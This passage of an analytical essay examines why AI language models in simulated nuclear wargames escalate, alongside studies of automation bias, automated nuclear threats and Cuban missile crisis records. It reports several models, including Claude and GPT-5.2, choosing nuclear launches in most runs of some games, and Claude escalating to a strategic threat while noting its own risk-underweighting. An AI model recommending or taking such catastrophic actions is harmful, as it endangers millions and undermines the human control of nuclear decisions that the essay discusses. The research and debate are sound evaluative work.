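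Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha comfortably ahead, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to use Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and the loss of millions of lives. Sonnet had nothing to lose in either language, so that can't explain the gap. Fear of retaliation can't either, because the rules excluded retaliation. The considerations in its reasoning did change, as we would expect if the reply is right.

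The experiment doesn't prove that those considerations caused the restraint. In English, with Alpha ahead, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. But the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so one may not have caused the other. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect, and four of those five launched in almost every run regardless of language.

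Every model in every run had nothing to lose, so having nothing to lose can't explain why one model launches more often than another. Someone who believes the argument from stakes could accept this and still say that it might explain why models in general launch more often than leaders do. I would put little weight on that explanation, because so many of its predictions depend on people being careful only with their own lives.

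The version based on fear is harder to dismiss, because the soldier and the judge presumably feel something about the people they protect. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot rank outcomes, and that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Something other than reason has to make the destruction matter, and Hume thought that in humans this is feeling.

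Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, showed that people can choose badly when the feeling is missing. Their players drew cards for play money from four decks, two of which gave large wins but lost money overall. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and moved to the good ones. Patients with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions did not sweat in advance and kept choosing badly, some even after they could say which decks were bad. Later researchers have disputed whether the sweating guided the healthy players' choices, because they may have understood the decks earlier than the experiment detected.

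Some of the tournament's transcripts look similar. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and Payne reports that it escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. Only the behaviour is similar, and it doesn't show that fear is what Claude lacked. The chess program has no fear either, and doesn't need it, because its programmers directly set how much checkmate counts. In a language model, training determines how much each outcome counts, and nobody can tell from the absence of fear how much weight training gave to the deaths of strangers.

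### What the argument leaves to evidence

Several of the disagreements are therefore empirical. The first step needs evidence that fear, rather than calculation or luck, held leaders back in real crises. The exposure version depends on how human players with nothing at stake behave in the same game as the models. Safety may explain much of the escalation if these players use nuclear weapons about as often as the models do, but it cannot if they use them far less.

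Researchers can test for representation by checking whether a model's choices change with the size of the described loss. Chupilkin found that models were less willing to start a war when the forecast for civilian deaths was high, but the only forecasts were "low" and "high", so the results can't show whether a million deaths count for more than a thousand. Fear is the hardest to test because nobody knows how to give a model fear and then rerun the game. Researchers can at least check whether calm human players play more like the models than frightened ones do.

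Deciding whether to dismiss the results or worry about them requires different evidence. It would have to show how a model behaves when nothing in the text it is given suggests a game or a test, and whether leaders who would bear the consequences of a decision correct for an AI adviser that faces none.

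## The view that games between AI models tell us only about AI models

Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and Reddie directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They object to AI-only games because no people are playing. In their April 2026 essay, they argue that a wargame is a method for studying human judgement, and that anyone who reads a game between models as evidence about how humans would fight a nuclear war makes a category error (treating one kind of thing as if it were another). Giving a model something to lose would not resolve their objection.

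### What goes missing when the people do

Panda and Reddie argue that two opposing groups misunderstand what wargames are for. One takes Payne's tournament as proof that AI will create dangerous new routes to escalation if armed forces build it into their systems. The other hopes that models will let planners explore strategic options automatically and cheaply. In an AI-only game, nuclear strategy becomes an optimisation problem, that of finding the best reply from a fixed list of moves. It wouldn't matter who played if wargames were meant to solve that problem, but if they are meant to show how people reason under pressure, the players have to be people.

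A human game produces more than a list of moves. Panda and Reddie also want to know which intelligence a player ignored, and whether working in a team made people more or less aggressive. Much of this comes out in the debrief, a discussion after the game in which players explain their decisions. If a team never considers a blockade, its players might say in the debrief that their senior officer once saw a blockade go badly and that nobody wanted to contradict him. The list of moves would not show this effect of rank and experience.

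Models also generate explanations of their decisions, and those in Payne's tournament were very long. But Panda and Reddie point out that it is hard to work out why a model behaves as it does, so analysts would end up with a more opaque version of the computer models of war they already have. Payne's tournament also had a single model represent each government, so it could not show a hawk wearing down a cabinet or a junior official keeping quiet.

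Panda and Reddie want AI in wargaming, mostly to assist the human players and the people who run the game. Before a game, a model could draft the scenario, check it for gaps and prepare answers to questions the players might ask. During play, it could help the control team judge an unusual move, or help a team think through how its opponent might respond. Afterwards, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when a player's decision didn't match their stated reasons.

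They add that none of this requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. That isn't quite true of the assistant used to think through an opponent's response, which has to predict what a group of people will do. If models are too unlike people to play Moscow in a game, a team should be wary of a model's predictions about what Moscow will do next.

### Whether a model can stand in for a person

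Although a language model is not a person, it could tell us something about human players if it reliably played like them, and researchers can test whether it does. Forecasters rely on weather models because they have checked the forecasts against what happened. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with players simulated by a language model and found considerable agreement, but also significant quantitative and qualitative differences in their responses. Because of these differences, it urged caution about following AI recommendations on strategy.

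Partial agreement between models and humans is hard to use, because someone who has only the model's result cannot tell whether humans would have done the same. The obvious way to find out is to run the game with humans, and then the model's result is no longer needed to learn what humans would do.

Leo Keay is more optimistic in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He uses models to study American nuclear strategy, including in an imagined conflict with China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider one with China and Russia in 2035. He gives the models a collection of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has them weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the exercise hundreds of times. In these simulations, the first use of nuclear weapons tends to come when a side is about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when the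 state itself is collapsing. The strikes are usually limited, and the most common outcomes are stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay says he aims to explore the paths a war could take, not to predict which one it would take.

Keay also reports that tabletop exercises and his own political and military analysis pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use. This is weaker support than it sounds, because he gave the model lessons from wargames, and its output may match what people do in exercises only because it reflects those lessons. His method could still be a good way to find overlooked scenarios to put to human players. Panda and Reddie, who want models to help write scenarios, would have little reason to object to this use.

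### League and Dawson's reply

League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They begin their September 2026 reply to Panda and Reddie by agreeing that games between models reveal much more about the models than about how humans would fight a war. They also endorse all the supporting jobs that Panda and Reddie would give to AI.

Panda and Reddie define wargaming as a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions. League and Dawson would replace "human" with "decision-maker", because they expect future decisions to come from humans and AI working together more often than from humans alone. To predict how the starship in *Star Trek* would respond to an attack, they say, you would have to model the whole bridge crew, including the android officer, and not just the captain.

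On this view, a model's tendencies are worth studying even if people don't share them. If a president's staff consult a model, its tendencies become part of how that government behaves. An opponent who knows which model they use might be able to predict some of its advice. League and Dawson stress that this requires only that particular inputs tend to produce particular outputs, whether or not the model has a mind.

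They also say bluntly that no one has established much so far. They compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The measurement becomes very precise but stays wrong, and only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the bias. They ask, for instance, whether a tendency to escalate changes when the prompt is in Mandarin or Russian. Touchent's Japanese results suggest that language can matter a great deal.

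Another problem appeared in their own Napoleonic games, where the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have been following the historical record. A model might do the same in a nuclear scenario that resembles the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and its peaceful choices would then be weak evidence of how it would handle a crisis with no famous precedent.

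These concessions settle most of the dispute. Panda and Reddie accept that AI-only games can teach researchers about what Payne calls "machine psychology", and League and Dawson accept that such games are poor evidence about people. Whether the games should be called wargames matters mainly to specialists in wargaming. The two pairs still disagree about why models escalate, as Panda and Reddie point to the training texts and League and Dawson to the goals models are given in a game. The argument over who will make future decisions is smaller than it looks, because a human can keep control of a nuclear decision and still take advice from a model.

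In a 2026 position paper, Glenn Matlin and co-authors accept AI-only games as stress tests but not as proof of safety, with good reason. A single game can show that a model is capable of ordering a nuclear strike, but a run of peaceful games can't rule out that it will. The next crisis may contain something that none of the games did, as GPT-5.2's change of behaviour in the games with deadlines suggests.

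The numbers are unhelpful even when the situation stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 60 of Touchent's English runs in which its side was level or ahead. Suppose its true launch rate in those conditions were 5%, with each run independent of the others. The chance of seeing no launches in 60 runs would be

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

That is unlikely but far from impossible, so 60 runs without a launch can rule out only a high launch rate. Even a 1% rate would be alarming in a nuclear adviser.

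### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

If a model advises and a human decides, the danger depends on what the human does with the advice. Take the earlier illustration, in which a 1.9% chance per answer became a 45% chance of at least one nuclear recommendation over 31 decisions. That 45% is also the chance of nuclear use if the leader does whatever the model recommends. Now suppose that the leader follows only one nuclear recommendation in ten, and would never have used a nuclear weapon without one. The chance of nuclear use falls to

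1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.1)^31 ≈ 6%

If the leader follows half of them, it is about 26%. The leader and the figures are hypothetical, but they show that the human's response, which no AI-only game measures, can matter as much as the model's disposition.

Advice can also affect a decision without being followed. Rautenbach points out that decision-support systems influence how people frame a problem and which options they see. A leader could reject every nuclear option on a model's list and still be worse off for having used the model, because the list contained no way to back down. Rautenbach also worries that people's existing biases tend towards aggression, and that AI could make this worse by shortening the time for a decision or letting human skills decay.

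Researchers call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the machine is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people in 2003, partly because of errors in automated identification and partly because crews were used to relying on the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an opposite case from 1988, in which the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

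### Experiments on following AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

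People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the recommendation came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about what it can do, while those who know a lot have learned its limits. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human.

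Horowitz and Kahn chose this task partly because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior military personnel, not for people in the White House. The general public is therefore a reasonable sample for their question, but the results are a weak guide to how a president would treat advice about a nuclear strike.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues comes a little closer. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future leaders. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

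| Share of rounds in which people changed their answer | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Adviser with extensive testing and training | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Adviser still in testing and training | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher rates of switching, 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, but on either set of figures the cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, and it made almost no difference whether that adviser was a human or a machine. The public's answers barely changed with either the adviser's level of testing or whether it was a human or a machine. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest military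 education as a possible reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, and guessing would get about half right. People who are more or less guessing have good reason to take advice, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice switched less. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later.

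A switch isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right, so Kahn and colleagues looked separately at the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's answer against the picture. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of those trials. That rate is low for a casual task, but it would be troubling if it carried over to an irreversible decision.

It is unclear whether a nuclear crisis would raise or lower these figures. A president would have more than seven seconds, and advisers to argue with. But a careful person can find the right answer in an aircraft picture, whereas nobody can tell from a recommended strike whether the enemy will back down. Unlike an aircraft classifier, a language model also gives reasons, and fluent reasons may persuade people who would have ignored a bare verdict. The cadets also had little at stake, receiving bonus points worth 0.1% of their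 course, so the study can't show how frightened people use advice.

Good performance could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Users who had come to trust a model after two years of good intelligence summaries might also trust its advice on a nuclear crisis, where it has no record.

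People often cite Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, as the real-world example of humans approving whatever a machine suggests. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They say the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the problem lay less with inattentive operators than with the rules their superiors set, and teaching operators to be sceptical would not have fixed it.

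### Threats that a machine would carry out

AI can also affect a crisis between humans without advising anyone. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because only the other driver can still swerve. The strategist Thomas Schelling used this idea to explain nuclear threats, which are hard to believe when carrying them out would be suicidal. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer has the same effect.

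The scenario is a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or strike aircraft, and he keeps control of the decision. In the other, he makes the same threat but announces that an AI system will launch automatically. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised people's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. People also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely.

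The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then put both threats to 117 British members of parliament. The MPs found them about equally believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the other. Yet their support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a computer they could not bargain with, or may have found it easier to justify backing down. With 117 MPs, nine points is about ten people, so the experiment needs repeating.

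These people were reacting only to a description of an AI system, and their beliefs about machines changed what they were willing to risk. A game between models would not show this effect, as Panda and Reddie would expect. But neither would a human game with no AI in the scenario, which supports League and Dawson's view.

### What governments have promised

An automated threat of this kind would break promises that several governments have made. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. At their last meeting, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having made policy commitments to limit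 AI in nuclear command. The broader count by Jensen and colleagues, from August 2026, includes seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

These are statements of policy that a later government can drop, and they still allow extensive use of AI. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials who worked on arms control, presents the agreement between the United States and China as only a starting point and describes AI as already beginning to enter nuclear command and early-warning systems. The American wording from 2022 goes further than most because it covers informing the decision as well as making it, but having a human read and approve a model's summary would arguably satisfy it.

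The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system shows that a promise of human control can require very little. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had switched the system on, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official would have had to decide based on the system's output, with no superior to consult, but a human would still have made the final decision.

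## Whether fear restrained leaders in real nuclear crises

The argument from stakes starts from the claim that leaders held back from nuclear war because they, and people they cared about, could die. The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented test of that claim. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks both governments prepared for a war that might have gone nuclear. Kennedy secretly taped his meetings, and notes of the Soviet leaders' discussions have since come out of the Russian archives.

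"Fear" in this claim could mean a feeling of dread, or only a judgement that some action would probably end in nuclear war. The difference matters because a decision-maker with no emotions could still make that judgement. Transcripts are good evidence of what people judged but poor evidence of what they felt.

### From an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy was at first inclined to attack. In the JFK Library (1996) transcript of his first meeting on the missiles in Cuba, on 16 October, he listed three options: a strike on the missile bases, a wider strike that included airfields, and an invasion. He had not made up his mind about the last two, but said "we're certainly going to do number one". Vice President Johnson also leaned towards a strike. That afternoon, according to the JFK Library, the military chiefs agreed that the United States should attack every significant military target in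 Cuba.

The danger of nuclear war came up at once in the Cuban missile crisis, but it didn't clearly lead advisers towards restraint. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted any strike to come before the missiles were ready to fire, because afterwards nobody could promise to destroy them all before a launch. He would strongly advise against attacking if he saw a warhead beside a working launcher. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought a sudden strike was less likely to provoke a Soviet response than a slow public build-up, because a build-up would push the Soviets into promising to retaliate.

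McNamara's condition soon became hard to meet. A few days later, officials at a National Security Council meeting heard that sixteen missiles were operational and that the Soviets could fire them about eighteen hours after deciding to, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026).

Kennedy explained his thinking to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, in a meeting on 19 October transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001). If he attacked Cuba, he said, the Soviets would probably take West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany and which the West had no good way to defend. His only remaining option would then be to fire nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative". He estimated that a Soviet attack on American cities would kill 80 or 100 million people. The argument for a blockade was "to avoid,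 if we can, nuclear war by escalation or imbalance".

This is the clearest documented link between the danger of nuclear war and a decision to hold back. Kennedy was speaking in private, three days before he announced the blockade, but he had turned on the tape recorder himself and knew he was leaving a record. He also held back because he expected Europeans to blame "trigger-happy Americans" for the loss of Berlin, and because he wanted to keep the alliance together.

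After hearing this, the chiefs recommended the opposite. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, said a blockade would "lead right into war" and was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. He thought the Soviets backed down when the United States stood firm, as he believed they had over Lebanon in 1958. General Earle Wheeler of the Army said the lowest-risk way to protect the American people from a missile attack was to combine a surprise air strike, a blockade and an invasion.

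Kennedy and the chiefs faced much the same danger from a nuclear war. When LeMay told the president that he was in a pretty bad fix, Kennedy replied, "You're in there with me." The danger gave them all a reason to avoid nuclear war, but they disagreed about how to avoid it. They expected different responses from the Soviets, so Kennedy chose a blockade while the chiefs recommended an attack.

Kennedy hadn't ruled out an invasion. According to History News Network, he warned congressional leaders on 22 October that invading would be "one hell of a gamble" that the missiles would not be fired, but said the government was preparing to take it.

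### The letters and the concessions

The Soviet leaders met on the night of 22 October, knowing that Kennedy was about to speak on television. According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), Khrushchev said he had wanted to intimidate the United States, not start a war. He said the tragedy was that the Americans might attack and the Soviets would respond, which "could escalate into a large-scale war".

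At the same meeting, he and his colleagues considered using tactical nuclear weapons against an American airborne landing and holding back the strategic missiles until further orders. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, persuaded them to wait for Kennedy's speech, because acting sooner might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. The notes are fragmentary, so it is hard to tell how close they came to giving an order. But for at least part of the evening, leaders who openly feared a large war placed the firebreak between tactical and strategic use, roughly where Payne's models did.

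The next morning they turned back most of the ships carrying weapons to Cuba. The *Aleksandrovsk*, which was close to the island and carried 68 nuclear warheads, went on to the nearest port.

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 26 October that only "lunatics or suicides" would attack the United States and that "we, however, want to live" (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962, embassy translation). He said he had been through two wars and knew that war ends only after it has "rolled through cities and villages". He compared the crisis to a knot in a rope, which would become too tight for either man to untie if both kept pulling. He suggested that if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, the Soviet military specialists there would no longer be needed.

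A day later, Khrushchev asked for more. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States also removed its own from Turkey, on the Soviet border. Kennedy's advisers disliked the idea. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* describes Kennedy arguing that many observers would find the trade fair, while others warned that it would damage NATO.

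In his public reply, Kennedy offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles, as Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) recounts. He did not mention the missiles in Turkey, but the same evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that they would be removed too, provided Moscow kept the offer secret and never put it in writing. Khrushchev announced the next morning that the missiles in Cuba would be withdrawn.

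Both sides had therefore given something up, which no model did in Payne's tournament. Kennedy hid his half of the bargain because, whatever he feared about nuclear war, he also feared that being seen to trade would damage him politically. He told former president Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal", according to History News Network, and the public did not learn of the trade for a quarter of a century.

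### How much of this was fear?

Khrushchev wrote the letter of 26 October to persuade an opponent, and in it he also insisted that all the weapons in Cuba were defensive. Whether or not he was frightened, it made sense to tell Kennedy that he wanted to live. The next day he demanded more, a change that the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) attributes to Khrushchev himself. This suggests that fear was not his only motive. He may have feared war and still thought there was time to bargain.

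The notes from 28 October are better evidence because Khrushchev was talking to colleagues. In Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), he first says that Soviet forces have orders to retaliate if attacked, then that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations". Dobrynin's report of the secret offer appears later. If the notes follow the order of the discussion, Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw before he heard that he would get anything in Turkey. This is consistent with him thinking an attack was close, but the notes don't record why he made the decision. In its summary, the archive says only that he "probably assumed" that Kennedy's patience was at an end.

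Two days later, Khrushchev did give reasons for the withdrawal in a letter to Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. He wrote that war would probably have broken out without a deal, and that millions would have died. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote in the translation published as Castro and Khrushchev (1962), *Cuban Missile Crisis*. But he was defending the withdrawal to an ally who thought he had given in, so he had reason to stress how bad the alternative was.

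Historians have often claimed more than these documents show. Blanton (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, writes that the accidents and near-clashes of 27 October convinced both leaders to strike a deal. Payne attributes their responses to intense fear. Both claims are plausible, and it would be odd if neither man was afraid. But the records show most directly that both leaders judged that events could run out of their control and that the result would be catastrophic. Any estimate of how much fear added to that judgement is a later inference.

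### When fear favours attack

Castro had more to lose in the Cuban missile crisis than most leaders ever have. On 26 October 1962 he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He argued that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that the invasion would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever".

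People have disagreed about what Castro was asking for. When his letter to Khrushchev became public in 1990, the Los Angeles Times and Deseret News ran nearly opposite headlines, *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62* and *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990). The second was a response to a report that Castro had wanted an immediate strike, and the letter does make the strike conditional on an invasion. The translation from the Russian copy, Castro (1962), *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, is also softer, since in it Castro says the moment is right for "considering" the elimination of the danger. Khrushchev thought Castro was proposing a first nuclear strike and rejected it because it would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first.

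Even on the mildest reading, Castro was asking Khrushchev to consider using nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. He thought an invasion was less likely than an air attack but still possible. Cubans would have been among the first to die in the war that followed. Castro was not indifferent to their deaths, but he expected an invasion to lead to a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union anyway and wanted his side to strike first.

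The logic is easy to write down. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *p* that the enemy is about to launch. Let *S* be the loss if the enemy strikes first, and *W* the smaller loss in a war that the leader starts, having destroyed some of the enemy's weapons on the ground. If the leader waits, and there is no war unless the enemy attacks, the expected loss is *p* × *S*. Striking first is better when

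p × S > W, or p > W / S

Suppose being struck first would kill 100 million people and striking first would kill 60 million. The leader should then strike once the chance of an enemy attack passes 60%. The argument from stakes overlooks that a leader who cares twice as much about every death gives twice the weight to both death tolls, so the threshold stays at 60%. Caring more makes a leader more careful only if the alternative to fighting is peace. When the alternative may be an enemy attack, the threshold depends on how much a first strike would reduce the death toll. If each side can hide enough weapons to retaliate fully, striking first might still kill 95 million, and the leader should hold back unless an attack is almost certain.

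Fear can also change *p*. Lerner and Keltner found that frightened people judge risks to be higher. This doesn't necessarily make leaders cautious, because a leader who overestimates the chance of an enemy attack is closer to attacking.

The balance of forces in the early 1960s made this a practical worry. According to The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994), in the autumn of 1961 the United States had 185 intercontinental missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, while American intelligence could find only four deployed Soviet intercontinental missiles. Soviet fear of that imbalance may have helped cause the Cuban crisis. On 16 October 1962, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, passed on the CIA director's suggestion that Khrushchev lived under the threat of American missiles and wanted Americans to learn what that was like.

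The Cold War historian Maloney quotes a 2005 interview in which Colonel General Matvei Burlakov said that the Soviet Union planned to strike first with nuclear weapons as soon as tension began to rise in a crisis. This is one retired officer's recollection, and military plans do not show what political leaders would have ordered.

### B-59, Petrov and Able Archer

Leaders' fear can restrain only the decisions that reach them. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and equipment failures on the Soviet submarines. Vadim Orlov, an officer on B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". According to Orlov, whose account appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba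 of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, and decided to surface. Many people now credit Arkhipov with preventing a nuclear war.

The evidence for that is mixed. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said the captain might have dived by instinct, and nobody would then have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had been shooting at them. He also played down his own part and how close Savitsky came to firing. Two more officers recalled that B-59 surfaced because its batteries were low, according to Ross's blog post on research by the historian Serhii Plokhy. The campaigning paper Peace News argues that these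 versions are compatible. It says Orlov and the other two officers all agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was submerged and then changed his mind, and that he needed the consent of two other officers to fire.

If Orlov's quotation is roughly accurate, Savitsky expected to die and was briefly willing to use a nuclear weapon anyway. He was angry, and anger tends to make people accept more risk. Some mixture of his self-control, his colleagues and the rules on consent seems to have prevented a launch, rather than the real danger to his own life.

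Stanislav Petrov was also an officer far below the political leaders whose judgement mattered, but his case tells us even less about fear. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, the system showed numerous missiles, and Petrov suspected an error and broke protocol by not telling his superiors. Other accounts, including some based on interviews with him, say that the system showed five missiles and that he called his superiors to report a false alarm. In all these accounts, he did not believe the warning, so his restraint doesn't show what he would have done if he had. He also had no authority to launch, and his superiors might have doubted the warning as well.

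Six weeks later, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the scenario, described in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021), fighting spread from Yemen to Europe, Soviet troops invaded West Germany and the outnumbered NATO side resorted to nuclear strikes. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for preparations for a real attack.

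*Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) argues from newly declassified American documents that NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise did alarm Soviet leaders, and that the world came closer to nuclear war than even many officials knew. The Conversation credits an American general, Leonard Perroots, with keeping the situation calm by not responding to reports that Soviet forces had gone on high nuclear alert. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) disputes the alarm, finding that the Soviet intelligence project that supposedly caused it was nowhere near operational and that Soviet-bloc observers watched the exercise calmly. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, notes that Miles's list of work on the other side fills a 33-line footnote, though he was not the first to question the war scare.

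Whether Kaplan or Miles is right hardly matters for the argument from stakes. In Kaplan's account, fear of a surprise attack brought the Soviet Union closer to war, and an American officer's calm helped prevent it. Miles argues that Soviet leaders were not especially afraid of the exercise, in which case there was little for fear to restrain.

### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Four competing explanations for the longer record of nuclear non-use lead to different predictions about how a decision-maker would act if it knew all the arguments against nuclear use but felt no fear.

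| Explanation | What held leaders back | A decision-maker that knows this but feels no fear should... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The taboo | A norm that nobody may use nuclear weapons | hold back if it has adopted the norm, but not if it only knows that others have |
| Deterrence | The losses that retaliation would cause | hold back against an enemy that can retaliate, if it gives those losses enough weight, and be freer to strike one that can't |
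| Military usefulness | Other weapons did the job as well or better | hold back where nuclear weapons would achieve little, and use them where they would work |
| Luck | Often nothing, because accidents and misjudgements happened to end well | behave no worse than leaders in the cases that luck decided |

None of these requires fear, but fear could strengthen deterrence by making a distant loss feel real. It could also strengthen the taboo if Payne is right about gut reactions.

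The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, when nobody could retaliate with one. The argument from stakes predicts this, but so do the other explanations. There was no taboo against using them yet. American leaders also had a great deal at stake in a long and bloody war with Japan, which gave them a reason to use bombs they thought might end it.

Truman's next decision fits the argument less well. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary on 10 August 1945 that Truman had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. A third bomb posed no danger to Truman. If Wallace recorded him accurately, Truman held back because of what would happen to strangers in an enemy country. His reaction supports the view that a player without emotions lacks something important, but it wasn't fear for himself.

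Deterrence also explains Korea poorly. Sergei Khrushchev, the Soviet leader's son, writes in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002) that only a nuclear strike could have saved the American position after China intervened in 1950, and that Truman firmly rejected one. That overstates Truman's firmness, since he told reporters that November that there had "always been active consideration" of using the bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only in 1949 and could do far less damage to American cities than it could by 1962. Truman's decision alone doesn't show whether he worried about a wider war, worried about wasting scarce bombs on poor targets, or recoiled from using them again, as Tannenwald's account of a growing taboo would suggest.

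The first step of the argument from stakes is true only in its weaker form. In October 1962, the danger of nuclear war was a reason for restraint on both sides, and Kennedy cited it as one before he acted. The danger alone did not ensure restraint, because Castro, LeMay and perhaps Savitsky faced it too and favoured force. Personal danger was also not necessary for restraint, if Truman stopped the bombing for the reason Wallace gives.

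## How human players behave when nothing real is at stake

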